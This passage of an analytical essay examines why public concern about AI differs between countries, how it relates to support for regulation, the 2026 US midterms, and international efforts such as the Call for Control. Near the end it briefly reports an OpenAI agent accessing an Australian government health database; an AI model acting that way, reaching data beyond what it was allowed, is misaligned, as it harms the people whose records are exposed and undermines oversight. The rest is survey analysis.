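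But these were employees answering online, and the Nigerian sample in particular was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Across whole populations, the pattern reverses. Stanford HAI found that AI adoption rises with GDP per person, so the countries with the most users tend to be rich, and people in rich countries are, if anything, more worried.

AI use doesn't explain the differences between individual countries any better. Economics Observatory cites estimates from a Microsoft laboratory that put AI use below 30% in Denmark, around 35% in Britain and above 60% in Singapore. Singaporeans are relaxed about AI, as we would expect if using it reduced worry, but Danes use it less than Britons and are also less negative about it. In the United States, a survey backed by the Federal Reserve found that 55% of adults used AI tools, about the same as the share who are mainly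 concerned about AI. Enthusiasts are also more likely to try a new tool, so even where users are less worried, using AI may not be the reason.

### Culture

The usual cultural story is that Japanese people grew up with friendly robots such as Astro Boy and with religious traditions that do not sharply separate living things from objects, while Westerners grew up with Frankenstein's monster and *The Terminator*. In the ISSP survey, people in Japan and South Korea were indeed more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery. Culture could also help explain why so few Japanese people are mainly concerned about AI despite high awareness and low trust.

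However, one of the earliest direct tests went against this explanation. In 2007, the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reported on a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots, answered by 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese respondents were not especially positive, and the Americans were the most positive. Nearly half the sample came from an online community for owners of Sony's robot dog, so it did not represent the seven countries well. The American result also shows how much a country's reputation for liking or fearing machines can change in 20 years. Japanese calm may also have other causes, such as a shrinking workforce that makes automation more welcome.

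In 2024, Xiao Ge and colleagues at Stanford University asked people in China and the United States to describe their ideal AI. Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to feel connected to it. African Americans shared some preferences with each group. People who place less value on controlling AI may worry less about losing control of it. But the researchers called their evidence preliminary, and they asked what people wanted from AI rather than what they feared.

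Culture also changes too slowly to explain how fast opinion about AI has shifted. The share of Germans who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 12 points in three years, and nervousness about AI in India rose by 14 points in one year. Culture might still explain why the same news alarms one public more than another, but nobody has tested this well.

### Language and the news

Shared news among English speakers may explain the gap that YouGov found between English-speaking and Western European countries. People in Sydney can read a resignation letter from a Californian AI company within minutes, in the original words, while a reader in Madrid may see a short summary the next day or nothing.

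Pew's 2025 survey, which covered all of YouGov's nine countries except Denmark, found a smaller gap between the English-speaking countries and the others. An average of 46% were mainly concerned about AI in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, compared with 38% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Trust in government doesn't explain the gap, since an average of 58% in the English-speaking group trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 52% in the other group.

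The gap was also wider among young adults. The averages were 39% and 26% among those under 35, a difference of 13 points, and 52% and 45% among those aged 50 and over, a difference of 7 points. Shared media would produce this pattern if young people get more of their news from English-language social networks, but a harder market for entry-level jobs in those four countries could equally explain it.

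Two things complicate the idea that speaking English explains concern. Italians were as concerned as Americans, and English is an official language in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, where between 19% and 31% were mainly concerned, and the main language of schools in Singapore. The link between English and concern seems to be confined to rich, mostly Western countries, which share much more than a language.

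No study appears to have compared what newspapers in these countries say about AI with how worried their readers are. Canada would be a good place to start because French- and English-speaking Canadians share a federal government and much the same economy but follow different media. A large difference in worry between them would be hard to explain by anything except language, news and local culture.

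### Age, sex and education

In most countries in 2025, older people were more worried than younger ones. Poushter and colleagues found the widest gap in Greece, where 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. Greece's old population raises its national figure. If half of Greek adults were under 35, a quarter were 35 to 49, and a quarter were 50 or over, about 35% would be mainly concerned instead of 47%.

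The same calculation for the United States changes the result by only about one point, because young Americans were nearly as worried as older Americans (47% versus 54%). They were the most worried young adults in the survey, and much more worried than older Japanese (38%) or older Germans (35%). Among people aged 50 and over, Americans ranked behind Brazilians, Greeks, Italians and Australians, so the high American ranking was due in good part to young adults.

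Young Americans have since become even more worried. By June 2026, the share of under-30s who were mainly concerned about AI had overtaken that of every age group except people aged 65 and over, at 59%, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026). The share among under-30s had risen by 24 points since 2021. Pew Research Center found that they also had the largest recent rise in the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs.

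*Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026), a Hungarian account of Pew's 37-country survey, reports that concern is rising among young people in many countries, not only the United States. It also reports that concern has grown among Hungarians overall, about half of whom expect AI to eliminate jobs. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the European Commission has found the same fear of job loss among younger European workers.

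Ipsos (2026) found that, on average across 32 countries in 2026, people under 35 were the age group most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and also the most likely to be excited by it (56%). Older people may feel both less strongly. If young people's excitement fades but their nervousness remains, countries with young populations, such as India and Nigeria, could quickly lose some of their optimism.

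Women are more worried about AI than men in many countries. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned in 2025. Men were more likely to have heard a lot about AI in about half of the countries, including Hungary (49% to 27%). Since about half of the adults in nearly every country are women, the gap in worry between women and men cannot explain why worry is higher in some countries than in others, although the size of the gap may vary.

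People with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the countries, and heavy internet users were less likely to be. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of everyone else. Most of these users are presumably young, so the differences by age, education and internet use partly reflect the same people.

### How the explanations compare

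The table ranks the six explanations by how well the evidence supports them as reasons for differences between countries, with the best supported first.

| Explanation | General concern | Fear of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in one's own government | Moderate link across 25 countries, though its direction is uncertain | Fits the four countries with comparable data |
| Language and news | Gap appears in two separate surveys, but nobody has tested the cause | Gap seems much smaller on extinction |
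| Income and awareness | Strong for expected job losses, weak for overall concern | Awareness doesn't fit the four countries |
| Expected national gain | Consistent, but partly circular | Untested |
| Personal use | Users are often calmer, but countries with more users are not | Untested |
| Culture | A few small studies with mixed results | Plausible for loss of control, but untested |

In Politico's September 2026 polling, Americans and French people were clearly more likely than Spaniards and Germans to see a risk that AI could destroy humanity. Trust in 2025 fits this pattern well, with Americans (44%) and the French (47%) less trusting than Spaniards (55%) and Germans (70%). Awareness doesn't fit, because Germans had heard as much about AI as the French. Neither does general concern in Pew's data, where Spaniards were slightly more worried than the French.

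With only four countries, the match between trust and concern could easily be luck, so it is only a hint. But it makes sense that trust would help explain fear of catastrophe in a way that job worries would not. An accountant in Lyon who fears for her job has little reason, from that alone, to think an AI system could escape human control. If she also thinks that nobody in government would notice in time, she has a reason to fear both losing her job and losing control of AI.

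## Do worried publics want regulation, and whose?

Publics that worry little about AI seem to want rules for it about as much as publics that worry a lot. In October 2023, majorities in all nine countries that the British government surveyed wanted independent experts to test powerful AI, including the three where more people expected AI to bring benefits than risks. Publics differ more over which government they would trust to write the rules.

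### Support for testing in nine countries

The British figures come from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. The polling company Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each country between 9 and 13 October, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The table shows the countries with the highest and lowest results on three questions.

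| Country | Larger group expected AI to bring | Highest or lowest result of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | More risks | 76% for independent testing (joint highest) |
| Singapore | More benefits | 76% for independent testing (joint highest) |
| Italy | More benefits | 65% for a government-backed safety institute (highest) |
| South Korea | More benefits | 56% agreed with the CAIS statement (highest) |
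| Germany | More risks | 40% agreed with the CAIS statement (lowest) |
| Japan | More risks | 59% for independent testing and 51% for a safety institute (both lowest) |

Worry doesn't seem to be the main reason people want rules. Fewer people expected risks in Singapore, Italy and South Korea than in the two countries with the lowest support for rules, yet each of the three came first or joint first on one question. With samples this size, a gap as large as the 17 points between Japan and Singapore would rarely occur by chance.

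The format of the questions probably inflated support everywhere. Deltapoll asked people whether they agreed that experts should test powerful AI "to ensure it is safe", which mentions the benefit of testing but no drawbacks. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised support further. No more than 13% of people in any country disagreed with the CAIS statement, so at least 47% of Germans neither agreed nor disagreed. Germany's low level of agreement therefore reflects indifference or uncertainty much more than opposition.

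South Koreans were the least concerned about AI of the 25 publics in Pew's 2025 survey, yet in a 2023 survey of nine publics they were the most likely to agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is only weak evidence that a public can have little general concern about AI and still fear catastrophe, because people can agree with a priority without being afraid, and the 2023 survey is three years old.

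More recent survey results from China are similar. In the 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, most Chinese respondents expected benefits from AI, yet Chinese respondents overall were only seven percentage points less likely than people worldwide to say it needs regulation. The Beijing students polled in 2024 also strongly favoured regulation, though few saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Americans show a similar pattern across party lines. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, but similar shares of both parties said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

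People can reasonably want safety rules without being very worried. Most airline passengers want inspectors to check aircraft, but few are afraid when they board. Some may be calm because they assume the checks are done, which would fit the finding that people who trust their own government to regulate AI tend to worry less.

### How far would Americans go?

Nearly all Americans want some kind of rules for AI. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish AI guardrails, including 74% who called it very important. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed them.

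The phrase about slowing down would have given most Americans a second reason to support the standards, rather than a drawback to accept. In the AP-NORC poll that month, 64% said AI was already developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. A question that mentioned a drawback they would feel, such as more expensive services or the loss of a local employer, would be a harder test of their support.

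Quinnipiac also asked respondents to choose among four views of what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise concluded from its September poll that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Most people in the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so many who share this worry must still prefer a slowdown to a halt.

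Support for a halt was about twice as high in an earlier poll. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that, among 2,000 American adults surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development.

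The institute has a position on these questions. It organised the open letter of March 2023. Three days after publishing the poll, it released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The poll described "superhuman AI" to respondents before asking about it, which may have shaped the answers, as in Monmouth's poll.

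The gap probably comes less from the sponsor's views than from the answers each poll offered. Quinnipiac let people choose a slowdown instead of a halt, and 47% did. If all of the 30% who chose "stop" and about 72% of those who chose "slow down" would accept a pause when offered nothing milder, support for a pause would be 30 + 0.72 × 47, or 64%. The match with the institute's figure is partly coincidence, since the polls were a year apart and "proven safe" is a stricter condition than "evaluated". YouGov's 2023 questions about a six-month pause also found support of around 60%.

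Polls with different sponsors found little support for faster AI development. In the institute's survey, 5% wanted advanced AI developed as quickly as possible, and in the AP-NORC poll, 8% thought development was too slow.

The institute's respondents distinguished between levels of AI, though less sharply than its campaign might suggest. Under current conditions, 57% opposed developing "expert-level" AI and 64% opposed developing superhuman AI. Of all respondents, 17% said expert-level AI should never be developed and 40% wanted a halt until developers show it is controllable and safe. Many people seem to object to how companies are building AI as much as to how capable it becomes.

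### Does the race with China weaken support?

The usual argument against slowing AI development is that China would not slow down. President Donald Trump has made this argument repeatedly, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, Associated Press). Statements like his can act as elite cues, signals that people use to form opinions on subjects they know little about. His statements may explain some of the gap between the parties on the speed of AI, but 54% of Republicans still think AI is moving too fast.

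Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 34% said somewhat important and 22% said not too or not at all important. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half thought the government should make competing with China a high priority, while about eight in ten thought the same about keeping AI under human control.

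People see less conflict between AI safety and leadership in AI in their survey answers than politicians do in their speeches. If opinion did not change much between June and September, at least 29% of Americans (86 + 43 − 100) think leading in AI is very important and also want safety standards even if they slow development. They may believe a country can do both, or they may never have had to choose.

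How much Americans care about the AI race varies by party and age. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners put high importance on leading, compared with 34% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The age gap was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over putting high importance on leading, compared with 26% of those under 30. More than a third of the under-30s said leading was not important. Young Americans have also become much more concerned about AI in general, so the argument about China probably persuades them least.

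Americans are also unsure which country is ahead in AI. Thirty-six per cent thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called them equal and 33% did not know. Someone who believes the United States is behind might want it to speed up, or might conclude that it has no lead to lose by slowing down. Answers to Pew's question cannot show which reaction people had.

None of these polls asked what people would want if the United States adopted strict rules and China did not. No published experiment appears to have tested this for AI. A simple experiment would ask two randomly assigned groups about the same slowdown, telling one that China had agreed and the other that it had refused. With about 400 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 60% to 50%.

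Experiments on climate policy, where countries face a similar problem, give mixed guidance. In 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve reported that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred climate agreements that more countries joined and that included small sanctions for violations. A year later, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found little support in 26 countries for cutting fossil fuels only if others did. People were more supportive of punishing countries that polluted, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty.

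The climate results may overstate how well support for AI rules would hold up. A country that cuts its emissions alone mostly loses money, while one that slows its AI companies alone could also fear that a rival will gain a military advantage. Politicians can use that fear in attack advertisements more easily than a financial loss.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, people trusted the European Union more than the United States or China to regulate AI effectively, and trusted China least. Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 34% distrusted the EU, 48% the United States and 60% China. When Pew asked again in some countries in 2026, the ranking changed.

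| Trusted to regulate AI effectively | 25 countries, 2025 (Poushter and colleagues) | Seven middle-income countries, 2026 (The News International) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

The second column comes from The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), a Pakistani newspaper's account of the Pew survey. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the other two.

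The 16-point difference in the table doesn't show that trust in China rose, because the two columns probably have no country in common. None of those five places was in the 2025 survey. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports that the question covered 12 countries and regions. Pew added exactly 12 between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, so it probably asked the question only in the new ones.

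The 2025 results already showed that trust in China was much higher outside the West. More people trusted than distrusted China on AI in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted it. The two surveys suggest that people in a good part of Asia and Africa see China as a credible regulator, while people in rich countries mostly reject it.

People's general opinion of each power predicts these answers so well that their knowledge of its AI rules probably has little to do with them. In Turkey, 55% of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those with an unfavourable view. The equivalent Turkish figures for trust in the United States were 57% and 12%. Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, told Euronews that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year and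 that this probably contributed to trust in China on AI.

In the Turkish figures, 55% of people who view China favourably trust it on AI, compared with 21% of everyone else. If 30% of people view China favourably, overall trust would be about 31% (0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 21). If that share rose to 50%, trust would rise to 38% without anyone learning anything new about Chinese AI policy. A quarrel over tariffs or a popular Chinese electric car could therefore change how many people trust Beijing on AI.

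Trust in the EU to regulate AI also varies with politics inside Europe. About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted it, compared with about four in ten Greeks and Italians. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing party Alternative for Germany trusted it, compared with 78% of other Germans. Outside Europe, majorities in Nigeria, Australia, Indonesia, Kenya and Canada trusted the EU, but about a third or fewer did in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil.

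Trust in the United States to regulate AI depends heavily on people's politics. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted it to do so, against 15% on the left. Trump was in office for nearly all of the 2025 interviews, so some of these respondents may have been judging him.

Younger people trusted China on AI more than older people did in 19 of the 25 countries. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted it, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. Part of the gap arose because older people in several countries were more often unsure.

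People may also admire a country's AI without wanting that country in charge. In Public First's June 2026 poll of 15 countries, most people saw China as ahead of the United States in AI capability, but The Next Web reported that China trailed on trust.

People trust their own governments to regulate AI about as much as they trust the EU. Axios reports that 55% trusted their own country in 2025. The United States is a clear exception. A Pew survey of 5,119 adults, reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot.

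Distrust of the government does not make Americans want less regulation. According to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, a Ukrainian summary of Stanford's AI Index Report, people in all 50 states were more worried about too little AI regulation than too much. Someone who expects officials to be lazy or captured by industry can still think unregulated companies would be worse.

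Many Americans would prefer experts to politicians. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide the direction of advanced AI, respondents chose international scientific organisations most often, and national government agencies came a very close second. About half favoured scientific organisations of some kind. Such bodies may be popular partly because people have only a vague idea of them and no experience of one taxing them or banning a product.

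### Did worry about AI decide votes?

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national test of whether concern about AI changes how people vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Two polls appear to conflict on how much AI mattered.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres (the warehouses of computers that run AI) were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) based the conclusion in its title on similar exit polling. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm, Cygnal, found that AI ranked last among the options for what drove people's vote, at 1%.

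The two figures can both be right. Voters in the exit poll could rate AI as important alongside other issues, while the Cygnal figure seems to come from a list on which they had to pick what mattered most. A voter who cared most about grocery prices but also disliked a planned data centre could be in the 56% without being in the 1%. The 2023 polls on extinction risk differed in the same way.

A Democrat who was always going to vote Democratic could also truthfully call AI a major factor in their vote, even though it didn't change how they voted. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), which drew on a survey of voters in all 50 states, identified exasperation with Trump as central to the result.

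Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argued that lawmakers' records on AI mattered, because 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were what it called AI boosters. Judging that argument requires knowing the share of all House Republicans who were boosters. If it was 80%, we would expect 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had not affected the vote.

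Newsweek's ratings of members of Congress on five AI topics also show why fear of catastrophe could hardly have decided the election. The two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres, so a voter who feared losing control of AI had little reason to prefer either party on that issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

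Campaign advertising followed the same pattern. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding the industry accountable, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Most of the advertisements tied technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption, and some warned of AI's dangers. The group argues that campaigns would not have spent the money without testing the message first. That is a fair reason to think voters respond to messages about data centres and billionaires, but it is little evidence that they worry about extinction.

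Spending on AI policy had mixed results. Gage counted $72.3 million from AI-focused super PACs, political funds that can spend without limit but independently of candidates. Funds that favoured faster development spent $27.9 million of this, and funds that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Two of the groups that wanted stricter rules opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that the pro-AI funds struggled to turn spending into victories. But in a landslide year, a group that opposed vulnerable Republicans would have had a good record regardless of its advertising.

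The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. These places were not a random sample of America, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported from exit polls that big majorities of voters opposed having one built in their community.

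Their objections were mostly local, about electricity bills, water use and damage to the environment. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and asked why the country needed more of them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought the anger came from a broader feeling that the world was moving faster and slipping out of people's control. That feeling might overlap with fear of a catastrophe, but votes against data centres can't show whether it does.

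In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for the newsletter Transformer the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but that the election would determine what happens to AI. He expected Congress to pass a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. His argument rests on the size of the Democratic majorities, the weak results of the industry's funds, and Republicans' new willingness to defy Trump.

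The weakest part of that forecast is its reliance on the president's signature. Hashim estimated that Democrats could have 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 House members, so they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Those Republicans would probably feel little pressure from voters, since about one in a hundred put AI first in Cygnal's count.

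## What do these differences mean for an international coalition?

A government that negotiates a treaty on AI has to bargain with other governments and also with the legislators, parties, businesses and voters at home who can block the deal. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game. He called the set of deals that a country would accept at home its win-set. Governments can reach an agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

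### How public opinion reaches a treaty

Suppose two countries are negotiating how long a developer must hold back a new frontier AI model for safety tests. Country A's parliament would accept a wait of up to four months. Country B's parliament would accept up to a year, but would reject anything under two months because its voters are worried. The two governments can agree on any wait between two and four months. If A's public became more worried and its parliament accepted up to eight months, the range of possible deals would widen. If instead B's public became more worried and its parliament insisted on at least five months, no deal would be possible, even if both governments still wanted one.

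Growing public concern about catastrophic AI risk helps a coalition most in the country that is holding out for weaker rules, but it can make compromise harder in a country that already wants strict ones.

Putnam pointed out that a narrow win-set can also help a negotiator. If A's parliament would accept only two and a half months instead of four, A's representative could truthfully say so, and B might settle for that. American negotiators can often make this argument, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The 34 senators needed to block one could come from 17 states with about 7% of the country's population.

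The Senate used this power before the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. It voted 95 to 0 to oppose any agreement that required cuts from rich countries without commitments from developing ones, including China. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it. An AI treaty that left out China would probably meet the same objection.

Public support for a treaty has little influence on legislators if few people vote on the issue. An American senator reading the autumn's polls would see that 86% of people backed independent safety standards for AI companies, but that about 1% of voters polled by Cygnal ranked AI as their top issue. The senator could reasonably conclude that voting against a treaty would carry little political risk.

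### What climate experiments suggest about treaty design

The terms of a treaty also affect how many people support it, and the best evidence on this comes from climate policy. In a 2013 study by Bechtel and Scheve, people in four countries saw pairs of imaginary climate agreements and chose one from each. The agreements varied randomly in their cost to households, how countries shared that cost, how many countries took part, who monitored them and the penalty for missing targets. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each. For example, if people chose agreements with 20 members 44% of the time and agreements with 160 members 56% of the time, the larger membership would raise support by 12 percentage points.

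Besides wide membership and small penalties, people preferred agreements that cost less and shared the cost by a recognised principle of fairness, such as asking richer countries to pay more. The four publics differed in their initial support for climate action but responded similarly to changes in an agreement's design. If the same is true of AI, negotiators would not need separate designs for worried and calm publics.

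Americans and Chinese people also seem fairly tolerant of other countries' failures. In 2019 Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer reported survey experiments in both countries which suggested that support for the Paris climate agreement would survive news that other members had missed their targets. It would be encouraging if this tolerance carried over to AI, though fear of a rival's military advantage might prevent that.

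AI also differs from climate change in which countries need to act. Nearly every country emits greenhouse gases, so nearly every new member of a climate agreement has something to cut. The leading developers of frontier AI work in the United States and China. A treaty between just those two countries could achieve a great deal, and a treaty with 160 members could achieve little without them. So people who like large climate agreements might have good reason to prefer a small one on AI.

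Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on an AI treaty. Such an experiment could vary whether China takes part, who inspects the laboratories, how long testing delays a release, and what access poorer countries receive. Negotiators would learn more from it than from another poll on whether people are concerned.

### What the Call for Control asks for

The Call for Control is the closest thing to a real test of whether governments with worried publics seek international rules. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched it on 21 September 2026. The initial signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Besides Norway and Finland, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia,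 Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The 20 countries have roughly 500 million people, about 6% of the world's population.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Stubb's office published, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards, report serious incidents to each other, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise. It asks UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

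The Call is not binding, so no parliament had to ratify it. Leaders only had to expect that signing would not hurt them politically at home, and few voters anywhere choose a party because of its AI policy. In Putnam's terms, the signatories have played only the international level of a two-level game.

Støre's account suggests that he was responding more to experts than to voters. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that warnings about AI had led him to contact leaders abroad. He said the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms manufacturers had announced they were losing control of their products. There is little sign that public anxiety pushed him, since Norwegians are among the people least worried about losing jobs to AI, according to the survey reported by The Express Tribune.

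The Call stayed open to other leaders after the launch. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because another had joined or because Finland has two signatures. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were still absent. The comparison below uses the launch list, so it omits any country that joined later.

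### Did the worried countries sign?

The table compares signatures with the share of people in Pew's 2025 survey who were more concerned than excited about AI. It also covers the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that France launched on 9 November. The list of signatories comes from the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day.

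| Country | More concerned than excited, 2025 | Call for Control, at launch | Paris Call, by 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | No | No |
| Italy | 50% | No | No |
| Australia | 49% | Yes | No |
| Brazil | 48% | No | No |
| Greece | 47% | No | No |
| Canada | Mid-40s | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | 39% | No | Yes |
| Spain | High 30s | Yes | No |
| France | 35% | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | 34% | Yes | Yes |
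| Germany | 29% | Yes | No |
| Japan | 28% | No | Yes |
| Nigeria | 24% | No | No |
| Israel | 21% | No | No |
| India | 19% | No | No |
| South Korea | 16% | No | No |

Australia was the only one of the five most worried countries to sign the Call at launch. This is weak evidence that worried publics have reluctant governments. Eight of the 25 countries in Pew's survey signed, including Kenya, South Africa and Turkey. If those signatures had been distributed at random, the five most worried countries would have included at most one signatory nearly half the time.

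The averages show no clear link either. Among the 13 high-income countries in the table, an average of about 39% of people were mainly concerned in the five that signed the Call, compared with 36% in the eight that did not. A three-point gap between such small groups means very little.

Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so it may be the wrong measure. But the few figures on fear of catastrophe are an even worse guide to which countries signed the Call. In Politico's September polling, Americans and French people were more likely than Germans and Spaniards to see a risk of catastrophe, but of the four countries, only Germany and Spain signed at launch. With so few countries, that could easily be chance.

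Countries where people worried more about job losses were also less likely to sign, at least in the survey that The Express Tribune reported. Four of the five least concerned countries signed (all except Sweden), and none of the five most concerned did.

Geography and personal contacts explain this list much better than public opinion does. Støre and Stubb started it, and six of the 20 countries are Nordic or Baltic. Sweden had held a general election eight days earlier, which may explain its absence. Public opinion also matters less in a few of the signatory countries, such as the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, whose foreign ministers signed and where the people who can reject a deal at home are mostly members of the ruling families.

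The clearest evidence that the government in office matters more than public worry comes from the United States. In May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement in Seoul agreeing that frontier AI could pose severe risks, for example by helping terrorists make chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the United States among the signatories, along with Italy, Britain, France, Japan and India, all of which were absent from the Call at launch. Between August 2024 and June 2026, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, while the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI moved only from 51% to 52%.

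The Seoul statement was less demanding than the Call, so the two lists are not perfectly comparable. Some governments may have been willing to agree that a risk existed but not to discuss a new institution with powers of verification.

Australia may also have had its own reason to sign. Two days after the launch, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics (de Mooij, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*). If he already knew about the breach when he signed, it could have influenced his decision more than public opinion did.

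The comparison shows that ranking countries by public concern is a poor way to predict which will join an early, voluntary coalition. Public opinion can still influence what a government does after signing, such as whether it pays for inspectors or passes a law that upsets an ally. It would also matter much more for a binding treaty, which parliaments have to approve.

### From the Security Council to the Paris Call

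AI was a major topic at the UN's annual gathering in New York that week. De Mooij found that 128 of the 194 speeches to the General Assembly mentioned it, compared with five speeches four years earlier. On 23 September, France, as that month's president of the Security Council, held the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

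Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Council for common standards. Amodei told it that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Tech leaders to UN*). British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that such warnings were right, so governments could not ignore them.

The American government disagreed. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" attempts to regulate AI globally (Schulze and Stoddart, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global institutions. In Quinnipiac's poll that month, 77% of Americans wanted American AI companies to slow down or stop. But few Americans vote on AI, so a president loses little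 support by disagreeing with them about it.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and cooperation but warned against forming an "us-vs.-them clique" in technology. He also urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and run. A coalition that began with American allies could easily look like the clique he described. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to rest on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese news report on the meeting (尚 and 谭, 2026). A consensus rule would let Russia block anything it disliked.

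The United States also leads a coalition of its own, Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips, AI and raw materials. By June 2026 nearly three dozen countries had signed a Pax Silica declaration that favours growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* names Norway, Finland and Australia among the members. All three also signed the Call for Control, so governments evidently see no need to choose between the two groups yet. They might have to if the Call led to binding rules on American companies.

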